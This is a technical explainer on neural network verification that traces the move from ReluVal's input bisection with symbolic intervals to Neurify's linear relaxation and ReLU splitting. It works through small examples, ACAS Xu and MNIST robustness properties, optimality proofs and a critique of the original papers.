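# From ReluVal to Neurify: replacing input bisection with ReLU splitting in neural network verification

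## How ReluVal verifies a network, and why bisecting inputs stops working

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network meets some requirement on every input in a given range, or to find an input on which it fails. Testing cannot prove this, because even a narrow range holds far more inputs than anyone can try. Verification matters because networks sometimes change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice, and engineers have begun to put networks into aircraft and cars. ReluVal and Neurify are two verification programs from the same group at Columbia University. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, which cuts the input range into smaller and smaller pieces until it can prove the requirement on each. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei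 and colleagues, 2018) presented its successor, Neurify, which mostly leaves the input range whole and splits the problem at individual neurons instead.

### The networks and what there is to prove

A ReLU network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Output neurons skip the ReLU. Everything else in the network is linear, so if we knew which ReLUs were passing their input on and which were returning 0, we could replace the whole network with one linear formula and check it easily. According to *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on a recent verification heuristic, a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N such patterns. With 300 ReLUs, checking them one by one is already infeasible.

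A property is a claim about the network's outputs for every input in a given range. A counterexample is an input in that range for which the claim fails. A verifier should either prove the property or find a counterexample, though it may run out of time.

ReluVal's main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) recount in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that the system's decisions were once stored in 2 GB of lookup tables, and that engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them in 5 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft). Its five outputs are scores for the possible instructions (do nothing, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly), and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.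 One typical property is that the score for "do nothing" never exceeds 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the drone flies at 1,145 or more. A proof of this property covers a single evaluation of the network. Sheikhi and Bak stress that it does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, which also depends on the physics of flight.

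The other test case was MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. The usual property to verify is robustness, which means that the network still recognises the digit in a given image when every pixel may change by at most ε. This limit, called the L∞ bound, applies to each pixel separately, so all 784 may change by the full amount at once. In both test cases the permitted inputs form a box with one interval per input, so the box has five dimensions for ACAS Xu and 784 for MNIST.

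### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

ReluVal starts from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If one quantity lies in [0, 1] and another in [2, 3], the second minus the first lies in [1, 3]. Pushing the input box through a network this way, layer by layer, takes little compute and yields a range that must contain every true output. Wang and colleagues prove this from the fact that at each step, including the ReLU, if one input interval contains another, its output interval contains the other's output interval. Each point of the box is an interval of zero width, on which the calculation is exact, so the range for the whole box must contain the true output at that point.

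The computed range can be far too wide. Wang and colleagues give the example of an input x that feeds two neurons, which compute 2x and −x, and an output that adds the two. For x in [0, 1] the output is just x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 2], which is three times as wide, because it treats the two terms as independent. Its upper bound of 2 requires x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second. This is called the dependency problem. The survey *Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) shows that the excess width depends on how the formula is written, and cites Ramon Moore's theorem that interval arithmetic is exact whenever each variable occurs only once. Writing the example as x removes the excess. But few formulas can be rewritten this way, and a network in which every neuron depends on the same inputs is unlikely to be one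 of them.

### Symbolic intervals and concretization

ReluVal's main remedy is to do the rewriting automatically, as far as possible. It gives each neuron a symbolic interval, which is a pair of linear formulas in the network's inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above everywhere in the box. In the example, ReluVal adds the formulas 2x and −x to get x before substituting the range [0, 1]. When ReluVal computes the next layer's formulas, it uses upper formulas for upper bounds and lower formulas for lower bounds, but swaps them where a weight is negative, because a larger value in the earlier neuron then makes the sum smaller.

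Wang and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20. Plain intervals bound the output by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove the property. An output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 at the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 at the second. With symbolic intervals, the output simplifies to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], so the property holds.

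No ReLU in that case ever receives a negative number. In general there are three situations:

- The upper formula is never positive in the box. The ReLU always returns 0, and both formulas become 0.
- The lower formula is never negative. The ReLU changes nothing, and both formulas pass through intact.
- The input may be negative or positive. This is an overestimated ReLU, and no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal sets the lower formula to 0 and replaces the upper formula by its largest value in the box, a plain number, unless the upper formula itself never goes negative.

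ReluVal loses accuracy when it replaces a formula with a number, a step called concretization. In a network without ReLUs, the formulas would remove the dependency error completely. In networks with ReLUs, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals cut the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic.

A small network shows the loss. Let x and y each range over [−1, 1], let a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y), and let the output be f = a + b. The property to verify is that f is at most 2.5. It holds because f is largest at x = 1, where a + b = (1 + y) + (1 − y) = 2 for every y. ReluVal's first upper bound, however, is 4. Because x + y ranges from −2 to 2, ReluVal overestimates the first ReLU by replacing the formula x + y with the number 2. It does the same to x − y, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. This is the dependency problem again, since f could reach 4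 only if y were 1 at one neuron and −1 at the other.

### Halving the inputs

When the bound is too loose, ReluVal turns to the box itself:

1. It computes the output bounds for the box. If they satisfy the property, the box is finished.
2. If they do not, it runs the real network on the midpoint of the box. If the result breaks the property, the midpoint is a counterexample and the search can stop.
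3. Otherwise it halves the range of one input and starts again on each half.

The last step is input bisection, which helps because concretization discards less information when the box is narrow. In the small network, if y lies in an interval of width w and x ranges over [−1, 1], then a is at most 1 plus the top of the interval and b is at most 1 minus the bottom, so f is at most 2 + w. Bisecting y's range, and then bisecting both halves, reduces w to 0.5.

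| Range of y (x always in [−1, 1]) | a at most | b at most | f at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| [0, 1] | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| [−1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| [0, 0.5] | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| [−0.5, 0] | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| [−1, −0.5] | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The proof uses seven boxes, four of which are final. The number of boxes needed depends on the gap between the bound being proved and the true maximum of f. Proving that f is at most 2.01 by bisecting only y takes 256 final boxes, and no number of these bisections can prove that f is at most 2, because w never reaches 0.

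Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of refinement can bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. Let w(X) be the width of the input box, and let L be a constant such that the calculated output range is never more than L times as wide as the input box. If every input's range is cut into N equal pieces, the union of the resulting output ranges is at most 2L·w(X)/N wider than the true range, so doubling N halves the guaranteed error. Because L describes the interval calculation and not the network, this bound does not quite justify their expectation that convergence will be quick for networks whose output changes slowly with the input. For example, the function 2x − x has slope 1, but plain interval arithmetic returns a range three times as wide as its input, so L is 3. The gap between L and the network's actual slope can be much larger in a deep network.

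The choice of which input to halve greatly affects how much computation verification takes. ReluVal estimates each input's influence on the output with a backward pass through the network, in which each ReLU contributes a slope of 0 if it is always off, 1 if it is always on, and the interval [0, 1] if it is overestimated. For each input, the pass produces an interval that contains the derivative of the output with respect to that input everywhere in the box. ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute value in that interval by the width of the input's range and halves the input with the highest product. This product is called the smear value in the literature on interval methods.

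ReluVal also uses these derivatives to avoid some bisections. If the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign in the box, the output only rises or only falls along that input, so its extremes lie at the two ends of that input's range. ReluVal then checks those two values instead of bisecting the range.

Both devices apply to the small network, for which y was halved by hand in the table. The derivative lies in [0, 2] for x and [−1, 1] for y, so the smear values are 4 and 2 and the rule would halve x first. The half with x in [−1, 0] then needs no more cuts, because f is at most 2 there, but the half with x in [0, 1] keeps the bound 4, and only bisecting y will lower it. The shortcut needs no bisection. Since f never falls as x grows, it reaches its maximum at x = 1. Both ReLUs receive only nonnegative inputs there, so ReluVal keeps their formulas, which add up to exactly 2.

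ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that floating-point error cannot produce a false proof. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples reported by Reluplex, the solver-based verifier they compared against, were rounding artefacts. ReluVal can also check the two halves of a box independently on different processor cores, and a scheduler moves work from cores busy with hard boxes to idle ones.

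The authors also measured what each component contributes:

| Component | Cut in average bisection depth | Cut in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choice of input by gradient | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity shortcut | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Each further level of halving can double the number of boxes, so a modest reduction in depth can save an enormous amount of time. A full tree of depth 20 ends in about a million boxes, and one of depth 10 in about a thousand. The table's figures correspond to speedups of roughly 10,000 times for symbolic intervals, 25 times for the choice of input and 1.2 times for the shortcut. These factors should not be multiplied together, because the paper's caption gives plain interval analysis as the baseline for all three, while its text compares the gradient rule with halving the inputs in turn. Even so, the tighter bounds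 clearly account for most of the speedup, and bisection handles the cases they leave unresolved.

### From five inputs to 784

Bisection works well when a network has few inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the main reason: narrower inputs allow tighter bounds at every layer, whereas fixing the state of one ReLU may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. Halving one of the five ACAS Xu inputs can narrow the range of all 300 ReLUs. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed every input except the distance to the intruder and let ReluVal keep bisecting after it had found a violation, to map where the violations lay. ReluVal cut the range from 400 to 10,000 feet into 262,144 pieces, proved 163,915 of them safe, and found that violations occur only beyond about 6,402 feet.

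In the convergence bound, N is the number of pieces each input's range is split into, so covering a box with d inputs takes N^d smaller boxes. The union printed in the ReluVal paper has only N members, but Alefeld and Mayer state the older theorem with N^d. Halving the error bound requires N = 2, which means 32 boxes for five inputs and 2^784, or about 10^236, for 784 inputs.

That is only what the proof requires, and a real run might need far fewer. The small network shows that the growth can actually occur. If y is replaced by the mean of k separate inputs, each in [−1, 1], the true maximum of f is still 2 and the first bound is still 4. But halving the range of one input reduces the width of the mean's range only from 2 to 2 − 1/k, so the bound falls only from 4 to 4 − 1/k. With k = 784, the bound is 3.9987, and the split leaves two boxes, each almost as hard as the original.

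The proof requires the mean to have a range no wider than 0.5, so the average width of the k inputs must fall from 2 to 0.5. Halving each input twice achieves this and produces 4^k final boxes. No other order of halving only these k inputs produces fewer. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one, so a box whose sides average a quarter of their original length holds at most 1/4^k of the original volume, and filling the space takes at least 4^k such boxes. The count is 4 for k = 1, as in the table, and 1,024 for k = 5, which is a trivial amount of work, but it is about 10^472 for k = 784.

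The gradient rule doesn't help here, since all k inputs have the same smear value. Monotonicity in x would still solve the problem for this particular network, but the 17% saving in running time suggests that this doesn't happen often enough to rely on. An image classifier is probably a milder case than the mean of 784 equal inputs, because some pixels matter much more than others and the gradients identify them. Still, halving one pixel's range barely changes the range of a neuron that sums hundreds of pixels, so an overestimated ReLU stays overestimated through a great many bisections.

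*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them and poorly as the input space grows. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the resulting growth in subproblems intractable for image classification. The most direct evidence of this limit comes from the Neurify paper, for which Wang and colleagues built a version of ReluVal that kept input bisection but used Neurify's tighter bounds. This version settled 15% more MNIST cases on average than the original, but it still usually timed out when ε was large.

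## Symbolic linear relaxation: the tighter bound and what is proved about it

ReluVal needs so many boxes because it discards a formula at most of the ReLUs it overestimates and can recover the loss only by narrowing the inputs. Neurify keeps a formula at these ReLUs by bounding each one with two straight lines, one at or below the ReLU and one at or above it. Wang and colleagues call this rule symbolic linear relaxation. Applying a line to a linear formula gives another linear formula, so Neurify can carry the neuron's symbolic interval into the next layer.

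### From Ehlers's triangle to two parallel lines

Suppose a ReLU's input formula, Eq, ranges over [l, u] in the box, with l negative and u positive. Setting each input to the end of its range that makes Eq larger gives u, and setting each to the other end gives l. Plotted against Eq, the ReLU's output is 0 from l to 0, then rises with slope 1 to u.

In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Rüdiger Ehlers had already enclosed this bent line in a triangle. The output is at least 0, at least Eq, and at most u/(u − l) · (Eq − l), the straight line joining the two ends of the bent one. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line. All three constraints are linear, so a linear solver can use them for every ReLU at once to bound the network's output. According to Wang and colleagues, Ehlers calculated l and u with plain interval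 arithmetic, which made the ranges too wide and the triangles larger as a result.

Neurify calculates l and u from symbolic intervals, which makes them tighter, but a symbolic interval has room for only one lower formula and the triangle has two lower edges. Keeping both would quickly become unmanageable, since a neuron that sums ten overestimated ReLUs would have up to 2^10 valid lower formulas. Neurify keeps the triangle's top edge and replaces the two lower edges with a single line through the origin, parallel to the top one:

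u/(u − l) · Eq ≤ ReLU(Eq) ≤ u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)

The upper line equals 0 at Eq = l and u at Eq = u, and the ReLU lies below it in between. The lower line has a slope between 0 and 1, so it lies below Eq when Eq is positive and below 0 when Eq is negative. Both bounds are therefore valid everywhere in the range.

Because the lines are parallel, the distance between them is −ul/(u − l) for every input. This is also the largest error of either line. The upper line is that far above the ReLU at Eq = 0, and the lower line is that far below it at both ends of the range. ReluVal's concretization bounds the output by the constants 0 and u. Its largest error is u, because the true output can be 0 or u.

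| Range of Eq | Slope of the lines | Largest error with concretization | Largest error with the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [−0.1, 1] | 0.909 | 1 | 0.091 |
| [−1, 0.1] | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.091 |

The new error is the old one multiplied by −l/(u − l), the share of the range that lies below zero. The error therefore shrinks most for a ReLU whose range is almost entirely positive. It barely shrinks for one whose range is almost entirely negative, but concretization already caused little error there.

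The rule adds very little computation because it only calculates a slope and a shift for each overestimated ReLU's formulas. The rest of the pass is matrix multiplication, which ReluVal also performs, and Wang and colleagues found that the speed of this multiplication largely determined how long the whole pass took. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position of an image, are also linear, so Neurify carries the formulas through them in the same way.

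### What the surviving formulas do for the output bound

Besides reducing the error at each ReLU, symbolic linear relaxation keeps some of the formulas' dependence on the inputs, so errors can cancel in later layers. In the small network from the previous section, the inputs x and y range over [−1, 1], and the output f is the sum of a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y). Both ReLUs receive inputs in [−2, 2], so both slopes are 0.5. The upper lines are 0.5(x + y) + 1 for a and 0.5(x − y) + 1 for b. The y terms cancel in their sum, x + 2, so f is at most 3, compared with ReluVal's first bound of 4.

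That is not yet enough to prove that f is at most 2.5, but bisection now works on x, which it did not before:

| Range of x (y always in [−1, 1]) | f at most, with concretization | f at most, with the two lines |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 4 | 3 |
| [−1, 0] | 2 | 4/3 |
| [0, 1] | 4 | 8/3 |
| [0, 0.5] | 3 | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | 4 | 2.4 |

The proof takes five boxes, three of which are final, against seven and four with ReluVal's bounds.

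The saving is far larger when y is the mean of 784 separate inputs, where bisecting those inputs took about 10^472 boxes. The gradient rule picks x because its smear value is 4, compared with about 0.003 for each of the 784 inputs. The bounds in the table depend only on the range of y, which is still [−1, 1], so the same five boxes complete the proof without bisecting any of the 784 inputs.

This network is a favourable case, since cancellation in a trained network is partial at best. Here the y terms cancel because y enters the two ReLUs with opposite signs and the two lines have equal slopes. Halving the interval of y first would make the slopes unequal. For y in [0, 1], the slopes are 2/3 and 1/3, the sum of the upper lines is x + y/3 + 4/3, and the bound is 8/3 instead of 2.5 or less.

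### Deeper layers need two ranges

Wang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that every neuron has a single exact formula until the first overestimated ReLU. After that ReLU, a neuron has a lower formula L and a different upper formula U, whose ranges over the box are [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂].

The simplest way to proceed would be to apply the rule with one range, [l₁, u₂], for both formulas. That is valid but wasteful. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU(L) and ReLU(U), and Neurify can bound these two separately, each over its own range. The neuron is overestimated when L can be negative and U can be positive, which leaves two things open:

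| Can L be positive? | Can U be negative? | Lower formula for the output | Upper formula for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0 | u₂/(u₂ − l₂) · (U − l₂) |
| No | No | 0 | U |
| Yes | Yes | u₁/(u₁ − l₁) · L | u₂/(u₂ − l₂) · (U − l₂) |
| Yes | No | u₁/(u₁ − l₁) · L | U |

If L is never positive and U is never negative, Neurify's relaxation is the same as ReluVal's. In the other three cases, Neurify keeps a sloped line where ReluVal uses a constant.

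Suppose the small network has a further ReLU that receives f − 1.5. The lines for a and b bound f between x and x + 2, so L is x − 1.5, which ranges over [−2.5, −0.5], and U is x + 0.5, which ranges over [−0.5, 1.5]. L is never positive, so the lower formula is 0. The upper formula is 0.75(x + 1), which runs from 0 to 1.5. If L and U shared the range [−2.5, 1.5], the lower formula would be 0.375(x − 1.5), which falls to about −0.94, and the upper formula would be 0.375(x + 3), which starts at 0.75 instead of 0. The largest error at this ReLU would then be 0.9375 instead of 0.375.

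The conditions in the table differ from those in the paper's appendix. Wang and colleagues list the same four pairs of output formulas, but in both the PDF and the HTML version they give the second and fourth the same conditions, that L can be positive and U can be negative. This leaves no pair for the case where L can be positive and U cannot be negative. The table's conditions come from applying the one-formula rule to L and U separately, and they agree with the paper's text, which describes the pair with two sloped lines as the one where both formulas cross zero. A verifier written from the appendix could accept a false proof, because it would use U as an upper bound even where U is −1 and the ReLU's output is 0. The duplicated conditions are probably a typing error, since the rule in the main text leads to the right cases.

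Two NeurIPS reviewers of the submission by Wang and colleagues also had trouble with the notation. One could not tell whether Eq stood for a formula in the network's inputs, which it does, or in other neurons. The other asked Wang and colleagues to keep the subscripts that distinguish lower from upper formulas, but the main text of the published paper still drops them.

### What the optimality proof covers

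Wang and colleagues call the relaxation "the tightest achievable" and support this with a proof that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum error. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at Eq = l and at least u at Eq = u, so its height at Eq = 0 is at least m = −ul/(u − l). The ReLU's output there is 0, so the line's error is at least m.

Any lower line with slope s must pass through or below the origin, so its error is at least −s·l at the left end and at least (1 − s)·u at the right end. These two bounds both equal m when s = u/(u − l). A steeper line increases the left bound and a flatter line increases the right one, so any other slope gives an error larger than m at one end.

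A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper found a shorter proof. Because the ReLU is convex, the best upper line touches it at both ends of the range. Shifting any upper line down by its largest error gives a lower line whose largest error is no greater, and shifting any lower line up by its largest error likewise gives an upper line whose largest error is no greater. The best lower line therefore has the same slope as the best upper line.

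The same reviewer pointed out that the result for the upper line is stronger than the result for the lower line. The upper line is the tightest possible at every point of the range, because any valid upper line must lie on or above the ReLU at both ends of the range, and therefore on or above the straight line joining them. The lower line is only the best compromise. Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound, and which one gives the tightest result depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

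Two outputs show the difference, both for x in [−1, 1] and a lower line with slope s:

- The output −ReLU(x) is never above 0. The lower line bounds it by −s·x, which is at most s. The best slope is 0, which gives the exact answer.
- The output x + 1 − ReLU(x) is never above 1. (A network can produce x + 1 with a second ReLU that is always on.) The lower line bounds it by 1 + (1 − s)·x, which is at most 2 − s. The best slope is 1, which is again exact.

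Neurify's slope for this range is 0.5, and its bound is 0.5 too high in both examples. A slope of 0 or 1 would be exact for one output and off by 1 for the other. Minimizing the largest error at the neuron is therefore sensible when the better slope isn't known in advance, but it doesn't give the tightest bound at the output. Later verifiers dropped the fixed slope for this reason.

The proof also assumes that the ReLU's input is a single formula. In deeper layers, L and U already differ because of errors from earlier layers, and the proof doesn't cover how these errors add up. Wang and colleagues claim that the output error is exponential in the error introduced at each node, but the appendix section they cite for a proof contains only the calculation of m and the optimality proof. It is easy to defend a weaker claim, that an error can grow exponentially with the number of layers it passes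 through, because each layer multiplies it by its weights. But if the later lines stay the same, halving the error at one neuron only halves its contribution at the output. Tightening early layers is still worthwhile, because their errors pass through the most weights and also widen the ranges on which all later lines depend.

### Where the new bound is looser

The upper line never rises above u, so it is always at least as tight as concretization's upper bound, but the lower line can be looser than the concrete lower bound. For a ReLU with input x in [−1, 1], the lower line is 0.5x, while ReluVal's lower bound is 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The line is tighter than 0 where x is positive and looser where x is negative, falling to −0.5 at x = −1.

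This can make the bound on the network's output worse. In the small network, the lower lines for a and b add up to x, so Neurify's rule can only show that f is at least −1. The true output range is [0, 2]. Neurify's rule gives [−1, 3], which is as wide as ReluVal's [0, 4] but has a tighter upper bound and a looser lower bound. ReluVal would prove immediately that f never falls below −0.5, while Neurify's rule would require splitting the problem first.

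Lower lines also affect upper bounds, because a negative weight swaps the lower and upper formulas. A robustness proof compares the correct digit's score with the others, so it always depends on both the lower and upper lines. The simplest case is the example −ReLU(x), where ReluVal's upper bound is exact and the new one is 0.5 too high.

Symbolic linear relaxation and ReluVal's symbolic intervals both give valid bounds, so a verifier could run both passes and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds, with roughly twice the computation. How much this would help depends on how often the lower line loosens the bound. On average, the lower line loosens it much less than the upper line and the preserved formulas tighten it, at least on the networks tested, where the new rule removed 59.64% more of the overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

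### Fast-Lin and the question of priority

Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), puts the same two parallel lines around each overestimated ReLU as Neurify does. Neurify carries a lower and an upper formula forward from the inputs, while Fast-Lin works backward from the neuron being bounded, choosing the upper or lower line at each ReLU by the sign of that ReLU's total effect on the neuron. Fast-Lin then searches for the largest ε at which it can still prove robustness. It doesn't produce counterexamples and can't refine a bound that is too loose.

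Wang and colleagues describe Fast-Lin as concurrent work with a similar relaxation, and the dates are consistent with that. The Fast-Lin preprint dates from April 2018 and the Neurify preprint from September, but the September text already thanks the conference's reviewers, so Wang and colleagues had finished a version some time earlier. They argue that Neurify has an advantage because such a relaxation alone struggles on hard properties, and they cite a test on a convolutional MNIST network. That test ran Neurify with its splitting step switched off, not Fast-Lin, so it supports the general point that one pass of bounds is often not enough but doesn't measure how Fast-Lin's backward calculation would have done.

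The three reviewers of the Neurify paper disagreed about how original the method was. One considered the two lines the main novelty. The other two saw a combination of existing methods and favoured acceptance because of the experiments. Each view is partly right. The upper line came from Ehlers and the symbolic intervals from ReluVal. The single lower line, which made it possible to combine the two without a solver call for every bound, appeared in Neurify and Fast-Lin at about the same time.

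The relaxation still leaves some properties unproved. An example on Wang and colleagues' conference poster has two inputs x and y in [0, 1] and an output f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), and the property to prove is that f is at most 5.5. Since x + 4y is never negative, the second ReLU is exact. The first ReLU's input ranges over [−3, 2], so only that ReLU is overestimated. Concretization replaces it with 2 and bounds f by 7. The relaxation replaces it with the upper line 0.4(2x − 3y + 3), which bounds f by 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, or at most 5.8. The true maximum is 5, at x = y = 1, so the property holds, but the relaxed bound is 0.3 too high to prove it.

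## Directed constraint refinement: splitting the most influential ReLUs

In the poster example, the relaxed bound of 5.8 exceeds the required 5.5 because of one overestimated ReLU, whose input is 2x − 3y. Where 2x − 3y is positive, the ReLU outputs it unchanged, so f equals 3x + y and never exceeds 4. Elsewhere the ReLU outputs 0, so f equals x + 4y and never exceeds 5. These two cases prove the property without any approximation. Neurify automates this splitting with directed constraint refinement, which splits overestimated ReLUs one at a time, starting with those that appear to influence the output most, and leaves the input box whole.

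### The loop

1. Neurify computes linear bounds for every neuron with symbolic linear relaxation.
2. It asks a linear solver for an input in the box at which the output bounds allow a violation. For a digit classifier, this is an input where the lower formula for the correct digit's score falls below the upper formula for another digit's score. If there is no such input, the property holds.
3. If the solver returns an input, Neurify runs the real network on it. If the network breaks the property there, the input is a counterexample and the search ends.
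4. Otherwise the input is a spurious counterexample, and Neurify picks the overestimated ReLU with the largest output gradient.
5. It splits this ReLU into two cases. In one, the ReLU's input is positive and the ReLU passes its formula on unchanged. In the other, the input is zero or negative and the ReLU returns 0.
6. For each case, Neurify recomputes the bounds, gives the solver the matching sign constraint and goes back to step 2.

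The property holds once the solver has ruled out a violation in every case.

ReluVal looked for counterexamples at the midpoint of each box. The solver's point is probably a better candidate, because the relaxed network already violates the property there. Wang and colleagues use the solver only to check whether a violating point exists. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) reimplemented Neurify in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. They use the solver to find the point with the largest violation of each output constraint, such as "the score for 7 exceeds the score for 1". If every point is spurious, they choose the next ReLU to split by its effect on the constraint with the largest violation.

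### What the sign constraints do

Neurify does not need a solver on the first pass, because it can find a linear formula's largest value over a box by setting each input separately. Under a sign constraint such as x + y ≤ 0, the allowed values of x depend on y, so maximizing the formula becomes a linear program. These programs are small, with one variable per network input and one extra constraint for each ReLU split so far.

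The constraints matter because each case's formula is correct only in its own part of the box. For x in [−1, 1], the output x + 1 − ReLU(x) from the previous section never exceeds 1, but Neurify's first bound is 1.5. Splitting the ReLU gives an output of 1 when x > 0 and x + 1 when x ≤ 0. Over the whole box, x + 1 reaches 2, which is worse than the bound before the split. With the constraint x ≤ 0, it reaches only 1, so the bound is exact.

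Neurify rounds its bounds outward, as ReluVal does, but its linear solver, lp_solve, does its own floating-point arithmetic without this protection. If the solver wrongly reports that a case contains no violating point, Neurify accepts a false proof.

A solver can also handle input regions that are not boxes. Wang and colleagues verify properties that limit the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). They treat both limits as nonlinear and use solvers that accept quadratic constraints. Only the L2 limit needs such a solver, because the L1 limit becomes linear with an added variable for the size of each input's change.

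### Three cases for the small network

The small network has inputs x and y in [−1, 1] and output f = a + b, with a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y). The relaxation bounds f above by x + 2, which reaches 3 at x = 1, so it can't prove that f is at most 2.5. The solver returns a point with x = 1, but the real network outputs 2 there for every y, so the point is spurious. The two ReLUs have the same gradient, so Neurify could split either one first, and the table starts with a.

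| Case | Constraints | Upper formula for f | f at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | none | x + 2 | 3 |
| a off | x + y ≤ 0 | 0.5(x − y) + 1 | 2 |
| a on | x + y > 0 | 1.5x + 0.5y + 1 | 3 |
| a on, b off | x + y > 0, x − y ≤ 0 | x + y | 2 |
| a on, b on | x + y > 0, x − y > 0 | 2x | 2 |

The property holds when a is off. When a is on, the solver returns x = y = 1, where the real output is again 2, so Neurify also splits b. The proof has three final cases: a off, a on with b off, and a on with b on.

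Bisecting x with the same relaxation also took three final boxes, but it does worse on tighter properties. It needs nine final boxes to prove that f is at most 2.01, and no finite number is enough to prove that f is at most 2. The three ReLU cases already prove that f is at most 2, because the bound in each is exactly 2.

The gap is much larger when x is the mean of k separate inputs, each in [−1, 1]. If the sides of a box in these inputs have average width w, Neurify's bound on f over that box is at least 2w(1 + w)/(2 + w). This is at most 2.5 only if w is at most about 1.71, compared with 2 for the original box. By the volume argument used earlier for ReluVal, such a box holds at most 0.856^k of the original volume. For k = 784, bisecting these inputs therefore takes at least 10^53 boxes, unless ReluVal's monotonicity shortcut applies. Splitting ReLUs still takes three cases, because the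 condition x + y > 0 is still one linear constraint, although it now involves 785 variables.

### Choosing the ReLU

Neurify measures a ReLU's influence with ReluVal's backward pass. That pass computes derivative intervals at every hidden neuron on its way to the inputs, so Neurify can stop at the ReLUs and use the intervals there.

In Wang and colleagues' description of ReluVal, the pass starts from the output layer's weights. At each ReLU, it multiplies the derivative interval by the ReLU's range of slopes, which is [0, 1] if the ReLU is overestimated. To reach the previous layer, it multiplies by the weights, swapping the interval's ends where a weight is negative, and adds up the contributions.

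Suppose the output is 2·ReLU(p) − 3·ReLU(q), and an earlier ReLU, h, feeds p with weight 1 and q with weight 2. All three ReLUs are overestimated. The derivative of the output lies in [0, 2] with respect to p and in [−3, 0] with respect to q. For h, the contributions are [0, 2] through p and 2 × [−3, 0] = [−6, 0] through q, which add up to [−6, 2]. The largest absolute values for p, q and h are 2, 3 and 6, so Neurify splits h first.

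The interval for h can be too wide because it treats the states of the two later ReLUs as independent. If p and q always had the same sign, the derivative with respect to h would only be 0 or 2 − 6 = −4. This is the dependency problem again, but here it can only slow verification down, because the scores decide which ReLU Neurify splits first and the proof is valid in any order. ReluVal's monotonicity shortcut could give false proofs if its derivative intervals missed a possible value.

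ReluVal chose which input to bisect by multiplying each input's gradient by the width of its range. Wang and colleagues describe Neurify as choosing which ReLU to split by gradient alone. Their stated score therefore omits both the range of the ReLU's input and the error caused by its relaxation, even though the split is meant to remove that error.

For example, the last hidden layer might have two ReLUs, one with weight 2 to the output and an input range of [−0.01, 10], and another with weight 1 and a range of [−1, 1]. The linear bounds on the first are at most 0.01 from the true ReLU, so it adds at most 0.02 to the output error. The second adds up to 0.5. The gradient rule splits the first, which barely reduces the output error.

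Liu and colleagues multiply the gradient by the width of the ReLU's range, as ReluVal did for inputs. They also use the slopes of the relaxed lines instead of [0, 1] in the backward pass. Multiplying by the width makes the choice in this example worse, because it gives scores of about 20 and 2. A wide range causes little error if almost all of it lies on one side of zero. Multiplying the gradient by the largest relaxation error, −ul/(u − l), would pick the right ReLU. Later verifiers estimate the effect of a split more carefully. For example, Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, count its effect on the relaxations of later neurons.

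### Why the loop ends, and what it can cost

Wang and colleagues prove that splitting every overestimated ReLU leaves no approximation error. If a box has n overestimated ReLUs, splitting them all produces up to 2^n cases. In each case every ReLU is either on or off, so the network is linear there and the bounds are exact. Any point the solver then returns is a real counterexample, and if the solver finds none in any case, the property holds. Neurify is therefore a complete verifier, apart from rounding error. ReluVal's guarantee is weaker, because bisection can bring the bounds as close as desired to the true range but may never make them exact.

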